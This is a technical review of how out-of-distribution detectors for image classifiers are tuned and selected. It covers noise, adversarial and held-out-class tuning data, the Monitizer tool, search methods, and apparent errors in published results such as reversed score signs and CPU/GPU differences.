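Collected OOD datasets contain real, varied images, and public benchmarks supply such datasets for tuning. However, someone has to select the data by hand and check that they don't overlap with the ID classes. Azeem and colleagues warn about such overlap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are otherwise a natural pair. Mondal and colleagues point out that in some applications the data are also expensive or too sensitive to collect. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) object that OOD data are hard to define in advance and that the selection can easily bias the result.

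A program can easily make distorted ID images for any dataset, but choosing how much to distort them is difficult. A slightly blurred stop sign is still a stop sign, and a monitor tuned to flag it will raise needless alarms. Azeem and colleagues therefore require enough distortion to turn an ID input into an OOD one. In the table above, energy's AUROC of 41% on changed contrast means it tended to rank the altered digits as more normal than the originals. Perhaps the network could still classify them easily, which would make them poor substitutes for real anomalies.

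Gaussian noise images contain no objects. A program draws each pixel at random from a normal distribution, so making them requires no data or neural network. Mondal and colleagues used a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128, and clipped the values to between 0 and 255. Researchers had already used such images to tune ReAct and VRA on ImageNet-1K. But noise looks so unlike a photograph that a monitor may detect it equally well with many different settings.

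Adversarially perturbed images look normal to a person but mislead the network. The fast gradient sign method makes them from an ID image x with the correct label y:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the network's training loss, and ε limits how much each pixel can change. Each pixel's value changes in the direction that makes the correct label less likely, whereas ODIN makes the predicted class more likely. Mondal and colleagues tried this method because such perturbations push an image into regions where training data are rare. The method needs labelled images and one gradient computation per image, but no retraining. It covers a narrow kind of anomaly, since an elephant on a billboard differs from a traffic sign in more than a faint pixel pattern.

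Held-out classes are classes that a program removes from the training data before it trains a new copy of the network. The copy is not trained on these classes, so their images are OOD for it. They are real images from the same source as the ID data, which makes them near OOD. The drawback is that retraining requires the full training set and the original training recipe, and someone who downloads a finished network may have neither.

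### Whether settings carry over to other anomalies

The choice between these stand-ins matters little if they all lead to the same settings, and Liang and colleagues found in 2017 that this was nearly the case for ODIN. They tuned its temperature and noise size on 1,000 images from one of seven OOD datasets at a time (five of natural images and two of random noise), then measured the FPR95 on 9,000 images from each of the others. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results.

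The exception was a set of small patches cropped from photographs of scenes. With settings tuned on these patches, the FPR95 roughly doubled on several other sets, such as from 6.3% to 12.6% on iSUN, another set of scene photographs. The six other tuning sets agreed because, according to the published settings, they all led to a temperature of 1,000 and a noise size of 0.0014. The patches led to the same temperature but a noise size of zero, which explains the worse results. Even these settings were much better than the plain softmax score, which had an FPR95 of 37.2% on iSUN.

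On a second network, a Wide ResNet, the tuning sets led to different settings but fairly similar results. Tuning on Gaussian noise instead of the test dataset raised the FPR95 by 1.5 to 7.9 points on the five natural datasets. Liang and colleagues found that results stabilised once the tuning set had more than about 1,000 images.

Other monitors were more sensitive to the choice of tuning set. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) repeated the exercise with the three-dataset scheme of Shafaei and colleagues. The Mahalanobis monitor's average AUROC varied strongly with the OOD dataset used for tuning, and for some tuning sets it also varied widely between test sets. In February 2026, Mondal and colleagues tuned several recent monitors on each tuning set in the OpenOOD benchmark in turn. On both a DenseNet and a ResNet-18, the FPR95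 varied so much that the monitors' ranking could change with the tuning set.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They fitted scores of increasing flexibility on OOD data and tested each on an OOD dataset twice, once with other images from that dataset in the fitting data and once with only the remaining OOD datasets. The difference between the two AUROC values, which they call inflation, is the part of the gain that comes from recognising a particular dataset.

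| Parameters fitted on OOD data | ImageNet-1K, dataset seen | ImageNet-1K, dataset unseen | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 weights on summaries of class distances | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| One weight per feature | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Compared with no fitting, fitting one weight per feature appears to raise AUROC on CIFAR-100 by nearly 14 points, but it lowers AUROC on an unseen dataset by 6 points. Fitting a single constant leaves little room for such errors. When Lee and Kang chose the constant on the benchmark's OOD validation dataset, they found no inflation on either benchmark.

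ODIN has only two constants, and its temperature hardly matters above 100. The Mahalanobis monitor of Lee and colleagues learns a weight for every layer from the tuning data, so it can fit the tuning set more closely. This would explain why ODIN transferred well and the Mahalanobis monitor did not. But the number of parameters is not the whole explanation, because replacing the 13 weights with a neural network of about 540,000 parameters that took the same 13 numbers as input added only 1.61 points of inflation. Lee and Kang attribute most of the effect to whether the monitor's input reveals which ID class an image is close to. They did not test VRA or PLF, so it is unclear how far their explanation applies to the monitors that Mondal and colleagues tuned.

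### Class hold-out tuning step by step

Mondal and colleagues propose a procedure that tunes a monitor on held-out classes and needs no data beyond the network's own training set. For a network with n classes, it works as follows:

1. Pick M classes at random and remove them. Train a new network of the same architecture on the remaining n − M classes.
2. Repeat this N times with different random draws, which gives N networks, each with its own held-out classes.
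3. For each network, sample S tuning sets. Each contains images of the remaining classes as ID examples and an equal number of images of the held-out classes as OOD examples.
4. Attach the monitor to the N networks with some settings φ, measure its loss on every tuning set, and average the results.
5. Search for the settings with the best average.
6. Do all of this for several values of M and choose one of them by measuring the loss again on freshly sampled tuning sets.
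7. Attach the monitor, with the settings found for that M, to the original network trained on all n classes.

The average in step 4 is

ℓ(φ | M) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σⱼ L(φ; fᵢ, IDᵢⱼ, OODᵢⱼ)

where fᵢ is the i-th retrained network, IDᵢⱼ and OODᵢⱼ are the two halves of its j-th tuning set, and L is a measure such as the negative AUROC. For the search, Mondal and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which models the results so far to decide which settings to try next, but other search methods would also work.

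Averaging over several draws matters because some classes are easier to detect than others. Suppose N = 2 and S = 2, and a program compares two percentiles for ASH. The 60th percentile gets AUROCs of 81% and 79% on the first network and 71% and 73% on the second, averaging 76%. The 80th gets 88% and 86% on the first but 60% and 62% on the second, averaging 74%. The program chooses the 60th percentile, but it would have chosen the 80th if it had trained only the first network.

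The procedure assumes that settings found on the retrained networks suit the original one. Mondal and colleagues expect this to hold when M is small, because the networks then share most of their classes. They also define the breakpoints of VRA and PLF as quantiles of the ID activations, so the breakpoints adapt to each network's scale. For ReAct, however, they tune the clipping level itself. Szyc and colleagues also found that the best monitor can differ between two networks trained identically except for the random seed.

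### The number of classes to drop

If M is too small, the held-out classes may cover too little of what could be OOD. If it is too large, the retrained networks differ too much from the original. Mondal and colleagues therefore tune M too, but they describe how to choose it inconsistently. They describe ℓ as a loss to minimise, such as negative AUROC or FPR95, but their formula for M and their algorithms use arg max, which, read literally, selects the settings with the largest loss and so the worst performance. According to the appendix, the search maximises AUROC, so ℓ is probably the AUROC itself in the algorithms.

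Even with the sign corrected, comparing AUROC across values of M is questionable. For a fixed M, all candidate settings face the same networks and held-out classes, so a higher AUROC means better settings. But different values of M involve different networks and held-out classes, so a higher AUROC may only mean that the task was easier. Suppose settings A reach 84% when the program drops 10 classes, and settings B reach 80% when it drops 40. The rule picks A, but B might have reached 86% on A's task. It would be fairer to test each candidate on the tasks for all values of M and compare the averages.

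The fresh tuning sets do not solve this problem, because they contain new images but use the same networks and held-out classes. They can be used to detect settings that are overfitted to particular images, but not settings that are overfitted to the classes the program happened to drop.

The published results also suggest that the rule does not find the best M. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues list the test AUROC for M = 10, 20, 30 and 40. Comparing this list with their main results shows which M the rule chose. For ASH and PLF, it chose the value with the lowest average AUROC of the four, and for the k-nearest-neighbour monitor it chose one of two values tied for the lowest. The best M would have added only about 0.9 points for each of these monitors. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the best and worst M differed by at most 2.2 points, for PLF, and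 by much less for the other monitors.

### Results against noise and adversarial images

Mondal and colleagues compared class hold-out tuning with tuning on Gaussian noise images and on adversarially perturbed images, using five monitors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. They used the same kind of rule to choose the noise level, the perturbation size and M. A rule that maximises AUROC would favour the noise level or perturbation size that is easiest to detect, which could put these two methods at a disadvantage.

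The CIFAR networks faced six OOD test sets each. Averaging the published AUROC values over the six sets gives:

| Monitor (settings tuned) | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, held-out classes | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, adversarial | CIFAR-100, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| ASH (1) | 77.9 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
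| k-nearest-neighbour (1) | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| VRA (3) | 74.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| PLF (7) | 86.0 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |

Tuning on held-out classes gave the best AUROC on 10 of the 12 combinations of network and test set for both VRA and PLF, the two monitors with the most settings. Mondal and colleagues suggest that such monitors can overfit to noise or adversarial images, and the results for noise support this. On CIFAR-100, PLF scored 13 points lower when tuned on noise than when tuned on held-out classes, and on handwritten digits the noise-tuned PLF scored 51.75%, barely better than guessing. Tuning on held-out classes had a much smaller advantage over tuning on adversarial images, between 0.8 and 1.8 points on average.

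Tuning on held-out classes gave mixed results for the monitors with one setting. ReAct did best with held-out classes on 9 of the 12 combinations, but ASH did so on only 4. The k-nearest-neighbour monitor did so on 10, but its wins on CIFAR-10 were by less than 0.1 points. On both CIFAR networks, the k-nearest-neighbour monitor tuned on plain noise beat PLF tuned on held-out classes, so choosing the right monitor mattered more there than having good tuning data for a flexible one.

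Each of the three ImageNet networks was evaluated on five test sets. For PLF, tuning on held-out classes gave the best result on all five for ImageNet-200 and on four for ImageNet-1K with a MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. Mondal and colleagues also claim five out of five for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, but their table shows three. Tuning on noise did better on the other two, which were textures (95.36% against 90.28%) and, by a very small margin, OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. For ASH, tuning on held-out classes did not give the best result on any of the 15 combinations of network and test set.

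PLF's results on the ResNet-50 also show that each kind of tuning data works best on anomalies that resemble it. Tuning on noise gave a higher AUROC than tuning on held-out classes for textures, which are far OOD. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, noise gave 64.50% and held-out classes gave 73.81%. Held-out classes had an average AUROC about 2 points higher over the five test sets, but a user who expects only far-OOD inputs might prefer noise.

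### How noise can mislead even a single setting

For the k-nearest-neighbour monitor, Mondal and colleagues varied k from 1 to 500. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 and photographs from iNaturalist as OOD data, its AUROC depended heavily on the tuning data:

| Tuning data | AUROC on iNaturalist | AUROC on textures |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise images | 63.8 | 95.3 |
| Adversarially perturbed images | 86.4 | 97.1 |
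| Held-out classes | 86.0 | 96.9 |

The network and the monitor were the same in all three rows, so the choice of k accounts for the gap of more than 22 points. Mondal and colleagues do not report which values the search found, but a made-up example shows how tuning on noise could lead to a poor choice. Suppose ordinary images score up to 0.6 with k = 5 and up to 0.9 with k = 500, while noise images score above 1.2 with both. Both values of k get an AUROC of 100% on the noise, and a tuning set can only guide the search if some settings do worse on it than others. A photograph of an unfamiliar plant might score 0.7 with k = 5 and 0.8 with k = 500. It would then score higher than every ordinary image with k = 5 but fall within the normal range with k = 500.

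Lee and Kang found that a single constant carries over to new datasets, but they chose it on a set of real OOD images. Their finding doesn't show that a constant chosen on noise would carry over as well.

Tuning on held-out classes avoided the failure here, but so did tuning on adversarial images, which requires no retraining. On MobileNet-V2, none of the three helped. The AUROC on iNaturalist was between 62.0% and 63.3% with each of them, so the problem there was more likely the monitor than its setting.

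### Comparison with tuning on real OOD data

Mondal and colleagues also compared their results with the published OpenOOD results, for which Zhang and colleagues had tuned the same monitors on real OOD images. Across five monitors and four ID datasets, class hold-out tuning had the higher average AUROC in 12 of the 20 near-OOD comparisons but in only 4 of the 20 far-OOD ones. The differences range from a gain of 2.7 points, for ASH on near-OOD data with CIFAR-10, to a loss of 3.4 points, for PLF on far-OOD data with ImageNet-1K.

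Mondal and colleagues call the two approaches generally comparable. That seems fair for near OOD data, particularly since the benchmark's tuning images have the advantage of coming from the same sources as some of the test images (TinyImageNet for the CIFAR networks and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet networks). But on far OOD data for the two ImageNet datasets, all five monitors did worse when tuned on held-out classes, by 1.7 points on average.

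One would expect tuning on stand-ins that resemble the ID data to hurt detection of far OOD data. Liang and colleagues had seen the same tradeoff in ODIN's settings. They trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as one of several OOD datasets. The best settings for the held-out classes were a temperature of 1 and a noise size of 0.0002, which give almost the plain softmax score. For the five other sets of natural images, the best temperature was 1,000 and the best noise size was at least ten times larger. On cropped TinyImageNet images, those settings cut the FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7%. Tuning ODIN on the held-out classes would probably have missed most of this improvement.

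A mixed tuning set might reduce the problem. A program could combine held-out classes with textures or another far-OOD set, measure AUROC on each, and choose settings by the average, or by the lower score if both kinds of anomaly matter. Mondal and colleagues did not test such a mixture.

### The cost of retraining and cheaper alternatives

Class hold-out tuning trains one network for every combination of M and random draw. In the experiments, that came to:

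| ID dataset | Values of M | Draws for each M | Retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 (1 to 5 classes) | 10 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 (5 to 40 classes) | 10 | 80 |
| ImageNet-200 | 4 (10 to 40 classes) | 3 | 12 |
| ImageNet-1K | 6 (50 to 300 classes) | 5 | 30 |

Each architecture needs its own 30 networks for ImageNet-1K. Mondal and colleagues consider the compute needed to train them manageable for image classifiers of this size, but high for large language models and for networks that label every pixel of an image. They tested only convolutional networks, which take less compute to train than transformers. A program can tune any number of monitors on the same retrained networks, but each new version of the original network may need a new set.

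Fixing M in advance would reduce the number of networks to train on ImageNet-1K from 30 to 5. Results differ only slightly between values of M, so a user would probably lose little. Reducing the number of draws is riskier, because the result then depends more on which classes the program happens to remove.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces LogitGap, a monitor that needs no retraining, and chooses its main setting, N, using OOD examples synthesised from ID information. The chosen value was close to the one that tuning on several real OOD datasets would have given, and detection was about equally good. The best N was 19 for a 100-class subset of ImageNet and 195 for ImageNet-1K, so setting N to 20% of the number of classes also worked well. A monitor whose best setting is this predictable can use such a rule instead of a tuning set.

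Another approach is to redesign the monitor so that it needs no tuning on OOD data. Hsu and colleagues did this for ODIN by splitting its confidence score into parts and changing how it alters the input, and they report better detection than the original. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (2022) presents a method with no settings to tune on an OOD validation set. With such designs, users don't have to find stand-ins for real anomalies to tune a monitor, but they still need a way to choose between monitors.

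## Searching for the best monitor and settings by trial

Given a tuning set, a program can attach each candidate monitor to the network, measure how well it works and keep the best one. Monitizer automates this for people who know nothing about monitoring. Azeem and colleagues give the example of an aviation engineer who has a trained network and her own dataset and wants to know which monitor to use. The tool can try all 19 monitors in its library on her network, tune them and return the best.

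### What the user supplies and what a default run does

Monitizer needs a trained network, saved in PyTorch or in the exchange format ONNX, and the ID dataset. If the dataset isn't in Monitizer's library, the user has to write Python code to add it. According to Monitizer's *Developer Manual*, this code loads the training, validation and test images with their labels, sets the image size and preprocessing, and registers the dataset with the tool. The user can also choose the monitors, the objective and the search method.

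A run has three phases. In the parse phase, Monitizer loads the network and data, and checks that the files exist and the monitor's code is complete. In the optimise phase, it searches for the settings that maximise the objective on validation images. In the evaluate phase, it tests the monitor on separate test images, one OOD class at a time. The user can skip either of the last two phases.

If the user supplies only a network and a dataset, Monitizer skips optimisation and ranks all monitors by AUROC at their default settings. The ranked monitors still need a threshold before they can be used.

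The ranking also depends on the OOD images available. Monitizer's *Evaluation* lists seven distortions that the tool generates automatically for a new dataset: two kinds of noise, blur, rotation, inverted colours, and changes in contrast and brightness. The user has to collect any other OOD images by hand. Without them, the top-ranked monitor for a traffic-sign classifier would be the one that best detects distorted signs.

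The online documentation of Monitizer (2025), which the developers started a year after the paper, lists four required inputs instead of the paper's two, adding the monitor and the optimisation configuration. It also no longer counts parsing as a phase. The user now requests the AUROC ranking with a command-line option, and Monitizer's *Input Parameters* describes this ranking as the only evaluation that works on untuned monitors. The source code of Monitizer (2023) lists 24 monitor names, but several are variants of the same method.

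### Random search, grid search and gradient descent

Let φ be a monitor's settings, including its threshold. In a typical search, Monitizer looks for the settings that solve

maximise D(φ) subject to A(φ) ≥ a

where D is the detection rate on a chosen OOD class, A is the share of ID images that the monitor accepts, and a is a floor set by the user. Without the floor, a monitor could reach a detection rate of 100% by raising an alarm at every input.

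Random search draws settings at random within given bounds and keeps the best. If a share q of all settings is good enough, n draws find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 5%, 59 draws are enough to reach a probability of 95%, however many parameters the monitor has.

Grid search divides the range of each parameter evenly and tests every combination. It always gives the same result, but with 50 values for each of the four parameters that Monitizer lists for the Mahalanobis monitor, it would test 6.25 million combinations. Grid search also wastes trials on parameters that matter little. With 64 trials and three parameters, it tests only four values of each parameter, while random search tests 64.

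Gradient descent changes the settings step by step in the direction that improves the objective. According to Monitizer's *Optimization*, it needs a differentiable objective and can get stuck in a local optimum. A detection rate stays constant while the threshold moves between two scores and jumps when the threshold passes one, so its gradient is almost always zero and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. To use gradient descent, a program would first have to replace these jumps with a smooth curve.

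Monitizer's default configuration file selects random search with a single draw, Gaussian noise as the OOD class and a floor of 70%. A user who switches on optimisation without editing this file therefore gets only one random setting per monitor.

With so few draws, the search can return a poor monitor, as in a sample run in Monitizer's *Output*. The tool tried thresholds of 19.1 and 49.1 for the energy monitor on a network for handwritten digits. It kept 19.1, which accepted only 43.16% of ordinary digits. The command names the default configuration file, so the required minimum was probably 70%, and the tool seems to have returned a monitor that violates it. In another run with the same network, a threshold of 15.0 accepted 72.73%.

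Suppose the tool draws thresholds uniformly at random between 0 and 50, and only those below 15 meet the floor. The probability of finding an acceptable threshold is then 51% with two draws and 97% with ten. A monitor whose threshold meets the floor may still be useless. In the documentation's second run, a threshold of 3.0 accepted 99.88% of ordinary digits but detected only 0.28% of noisy ones.

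If a monitor has a single score, a program doesn't have to search for the threshold. Raising more alarms can never lower the detection rate, so the best threshold is the one at which the monitor accepts just the required share of ID images. The program can find that threshold by sorting the ID scores, then search only the internal settings.

### How the accuracy floor changes the choice

In the digit-network run that targeted CIFAR-10 photographs with a floor of 70%, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors with random search. The test results, in per cent, were:

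| Monitor | Digits accepted | False alarm rate | Photographs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 71.13 | 28.87 | 99 |
| Energy | 96.73 | 3.27 | 17 |
| Box | 90.95 | 9.05 | 0 |
| ODIN | 83.16 | 16.84 | 2 |

All four monitors meet the 70% floor, so a program would choose the Gaussian monitor. With a floor of 90%, only the energy and box monitors qualify, and the program would choose the energy monitor even though it misses 83% of the photographs. A floor of 70% is low for most uses, since three in ten ordinary traffic signs could trigger an alarm. The right floor depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

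Azeem and colleagues did not tune the monitors again for a higher floor. With looser thresholds, the Gaussian monitor might accept 90% of digits and still detect far more than 17% of the photographs. The energy monitor accepted far more digits than the 70% floor required, so a better search would probably have raised its detection rate. A program should therefore repeat the search for each floor instead of filtering old results.

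The box monitor and ODIN raised alarms more often on ordinary digits than on photographs, which is worse than raising alarms at random. Requiring a minimum ID accuracy doesn't exclude such monitors, so a program could also require the detection rate to exceed the false alarm rate.

The photograph results also have a wide margin of error because the test set seems to contain only 100 photographs. In the documentation's sample run, the energy monitor detected 84% of the photographs and raised false alarms on 56.84% of the digits. If there were 100 photographs and 10,000 digits, the share of alarms caused by photographs would be 84/(84 + 5,684) = 1.456%, which matches the printed precision. Monitizer can compute a 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n images:

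p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 17% and n = 100, this gives 17% ± 7.4 points. That is precise enough to separate energy from the Gaussian monitor, but not to choose between two monitors that differ by 5 points.

It's also easy to state a floor incorrectly. In another example from Azeem and colleagues, an engineer asks for a monitor that labels no more than 80% of good radar images as noisy. Taken literally, this sets a floor of only 20% for good images labeled correctly.

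### Weighted objectives and the Pareto frontier

A user may care about several OOD classes at once. Monitizer then gives each class c a weight w_c and maximises the weighted sum

J(φ) = Σ_c w_c · D_c(φ)

The tool repeats the search for several sets of weights and returns one monitor for each, to sample the Pareto frontier, the set of monitors that cannot be improved on one class without getting worse on another. It draws a plot for two classes and prints a table for more.

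The documentation shows such a run for the energy monitor with noisy and rotated digits as the two classes:

| Weight on noise | Weight on rotation | Digits accepted (%) | Noisy digits detected (%) | Rotated digits detected (%) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.88 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 97.92 | 6.83 | 7.84 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85.86 | 32.60 | 30.68 | 12.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 72.73 | 51.41 | 47.70 | 15.0 |
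| 0 | 1 | 96.23 | 10.53 | 11.58 | 8.4 |

The monitor in the fourth row detects more of both classes than any other, so these five monitors do not form a Pareto frontier for the two classes. The temperature was 1 in every row, so only the threshold varied, and a higher threshold raised both detection rates. There was therefore no tradeoff between the two classes for the weights to control. The rows probably differ because the search happened to try different thresholds.

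A finer search supports this reading. Azeem and colleagues tuned the energy monitor with a grid of 50 splits per parameter, this time to detect CIFAR-10 photographs and Japanese characters while accepting at least 70% of digits. The search found the same balance for every weighting except the one that put all the weight on the photographs. A real tradeoff is more likely when the program can also vary internal settings or switch between monitors.

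A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose monitor A detects 90% of noisy signs and 10% of unfamiliar ones, B detects 10% of noisy signs and 90% of unfamiliar ones, and C detects 45% of both. If the weights add up to one, C's weighted sum is always 45%, while the better of A and B reaches at least 50%. No choice of weights therefore selects C, although it's the only one reasonably useful for both classes. A program that maximised the lower of the two detection rates would choose C.

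### Scores that appear to be reversed

The default ranking uses the AUROC of untuned monitors. Azeem and colleagues published these values for all monitors except the box monitor, using a fully connected digit network and 12 kinds of OOD images. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with the average over all 12 kinds calculated from the published values.

| Monitor | Gaussian noise | Inverted colours | CIFAR-10 photographs | Average of 12 |
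|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (on a GPU) | 62 | 100 | 100 | 77.5 |
| ReAct | 56 | 92 | 86 | 70.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 61 | 56 | 78 | 67.6 |
| Energy | 65 | 21 | 75 | 64.5 |
| GradNorm | 89 | 0 | 0 | 57.2 |
| Largest logit | 35 | 79 | 25 | 35.4 |
| Gaussian | 48 | 0 | 6 | 28.5 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 48 | 0 | 2 | 27.6 |

GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of a gradient in the network, is the best of the 19 monitors on Gaussian noise but gets 0% on inverted images. Azeem and colleagues take this as evidence that users must know which anomalies they want to detect. That explanation may hold for GradNorm, but some of the other low values look more like the result of a reversed sign in the score, which would turn an AUROC of 98% into 2%. Azeem and colleagues do not mention this possibility, so it is an inference from their numbers.

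The strongest evidence comes from energy and the largest logit. For K classes with largest logit m,

m ≤ log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) ≤ m + log K

The middle term is the energy at temperature 1 with its sign reversed. With ten classes, log K is 2.3, so the middle term exceeds the largest logit by at most 2.3. Thresholds of 3 and 19 accepted 99.88% and 43.16% of digits, so the middle term varies by much more than 2.3 between digits. The two monitors should therefore rank images in nearly the same order and have nearly the same AUROC. Instead, their AUROC values add up to 99% or 100% for each of the 12 kinds of OOD images, as they would if one score were reversed. The tuned energy monitor raised alarms on more photographs than digits, so the largest logit is probably the reversed score.

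The Gaussian monitor's results support the same conclusion. After tuning, it detected all inverted images with a false alarm rate of 28.87%. An ROC curve through this point stays at 100% detection for all higher false alarm rates, so its area is at least 71.13%, but the published AUROC is 0%. This comparison is less exact because the tuned monitor has several thresholds and may not use the same score.

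The k-nearest-neighbour monitor's results would also make more sense if its scores were reversed. Its AUROC of 2% on photographs would otherwise mean that photographs usually lie closer to the training digits than other digits do. However, a wrong sign can't explain GradNorm's results, because with its scores reversed, GradNorm would detect inverted images perfectly but have an AUROC of only 11% on Gaussian noise.

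If these scores are reversed, an automatic ranking would discard good monitors. The k-nearest-neighbour monitor has the lowest average of the 19. With the sign of its scores reversed, it would average 72.4% and come third, behind the Mahalanobis monitor and its relative variant.

Such an error could easily arise because monitors' scores can run in opposite directions. In the code in Monitizer's manual, the energy monitor returns a score that is high for familiar inputs, whereas a distance is high for unfamiliar ones. A program that computes AUROC for both has to reverse one of them, and the manual gives no rule for the direction of a custom score. The current AUROC list still includes the largest logit and the k-nearest-neighbour monitor, but it replaces the Gaussian monitor, which has no single score according to the manual, with a one-layer version. The default ranking therefore no longer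 includes the Gaussian monitor, which detected the most photographs after tuning.

A program can check the direction of a score without any OOD data. For example, a training image has a distance of zero to itself, so the k-nearest-neighbour monitor with k = 1 must score it as normal. The largest-logit monitor must score an input as more normal when its top logit rises. Reversing every score that falls below 50% on the tuning set would be riskier, because some monitors with the correct direction still rank certain anomalies as normal, and reversing them would harm detection of other anomalies.

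### Different results on a CPU and a GPU

The best monitor can also depend on the hardware. When Azeem and colleagues ran the Mahalanobis monitor on inverted images, its AUROC was 100% on a GPU but 12% on a CPU. On CIFAR-10 photographs it fell from 100% to 46%, and the relative Mahalanobis monitor changed almost as much. No other monitor was affected.

Azeem and colleagues found that numbers computed on the two kinds of processor differed by up to 0.000001. They traced the problem to scikit-learn's function for estimating the covariance matrix, whose output could differ by as much as 10,000 in total.

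Inverting the covariance matrix may have amplified rounding differences between the processors. If a neuron is almost constant on the training digits, rounding might give it a standard deviation of 0.000001 on one processor and 0.000002 on the other. A new image that changes this neuron's value by 0.01 then adds (0.01/0.000001)² = 100 million to the squared distance on the first processor and 25 million on the second. This difference can outweigh the contributions of all the other neurons. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it.

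Averaged over the 12 kinds of OOD images, the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC dropped from 77.5% on the GPU to 48.8% on the CPU. A program that ranks monitors by this average would choose Mahalanobis on a computer with a GPU and ReAct on one without. If the k-nearest-neighbour score is reversed, the k-nearest-neighbour monitor would have been the right choice on the CPU.

The developers have since written new versions of both Mahalanobis monitors. Monitizer still contains the old code, but the current AUROC list includes only the new versions.

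### Other software libraries

OpenOOD and PyTorch-OOD also collect many monitors and datasets. Zhang and colleagues tuned OpenOOD's monitors on validation data, so Azeem and colleagues went too far when they wrote in their 2024 comparison that OpenOOD doesn't support tuning of settings. Unlike both, Monitizer lets the user set the objective and the accuracy floor, and it generates distorted images for any ID dataset.

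PyTorch-OOD provides monitors but leaves the choice between them to the user. In the current version, pytorch-ood's *Detectors* describes a common interface: the user fits a monitor on ID data if it needs fitting, then calls it to get scores. Some of the monitors also work on networks that label every pixel of an image. Scores are always larger for outliers, and pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.maxlogit* accordingly defines the largest-logit score with a minus sign:

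−max_y f_y(x)

The scio library's *Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses the opposite rule, counting an input as OOD if its score is at or below the threshold. Either rule works if every monitor in a library follows it. But if someone copies a monitor from PyTorch-OOD into scio without changing the sign of its scores, the monitor flags the most familiar inputs as OOD.

### Running times and failed monitors

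Azeem and colleagues ran their experiments on a 2.85 GHz processor with 190 GB of memory. The runs took 105 to 2,198 seconds on handwritten digits and 142 to 16,805 seconds (about 4 hours and 40 minutes) on CIFAR-10. Azeem and colleagues don't guarantee run times for other cases, because the time depends on the network, the monitor and the objective.

Much of this time may be avoidable. In the manual's code, the energy monitor runs all images through the network again each time it computes scores, although neither the threshold nor the temperature changes the logits. In the sample run, each draw took 2.86 seconds, so 1,000 draws would take about 48 minutes. A program that stored the logits once could test most of these settings almost instantly. Stored logits don't help with ODIN's noise size, because changing it alters the input image and therefore the logits.

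When a search is slow, Monitizer's *FAQ* recommends fixing one parameter by hand. But a user with no knowledge of monitoring can't be expected to know which parameter to fix, or at what value.

Monitors can also fail to run. The box monitor ran out of memory on CIFAR-10, so Azeem and colleagues could compare only the other three on that dataset. When a monitor fails, Monitizer can log the error and move on to the next monitor. The resulting ranking may lack a good monitor, and Monitizer saves a log file only if the user specifies where to put it.

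### When Bayesian optimisation or early stopping helps

Random search ignores the results of earlier trials, whereas Bayesian optimisation, which Mondal and colleagues used, fits a statistical model to them. For each untested setting, the model predicts an AUROC with a mean m and a standard deviation s. If f* is the best AUROC so far, a common rule is to test the setting with the highest expected improvement,

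EI = (m − f*) · Φ(z) + s · n(z), where z = (m − f*)/s

Here Φ and n are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best AUROC so far is 80%. The model predicts 81% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 79% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected improvement is 1.00 point for A and 1.53 points for B, so the program tests B next. B is probably worse than the current best, but it has a chance of being much better.

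Bayesian optimisation is worthwhile when each trial takes a long time and good settings are rare. In class hold-out tuning, every trial requires testing the monitor on several retrained networks. PLF has seven parameters to tune. If each had to be in the best third of its range, only one in 2,187 random draws would be good enough, and it would take about 6,550 draws to have a 95% chance of finding one. Bayesian optimisation can need far fewer trials if similar settings give similar results.

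Random search or a small grid is enough when a monitor has one parameter or when stored activations make trials very fast. Fitting the statistical model could then take longer than running the trials it saves. Choices without a natural order, such as which monitor to use, also give the model little information, so it's simpler to run a separate search for each monitor.

Early stopping saves time by dropping weak candidates before testing them fully. For example, a program could test 64 settings on 500 images each, the best 16 on 2,000 images and the best 4 of those on 8,000. Each round requires 32,000 scores, for a total of 96,000. Testing all 64 settings on 8,000 images would require 512,000, more than five times as many.

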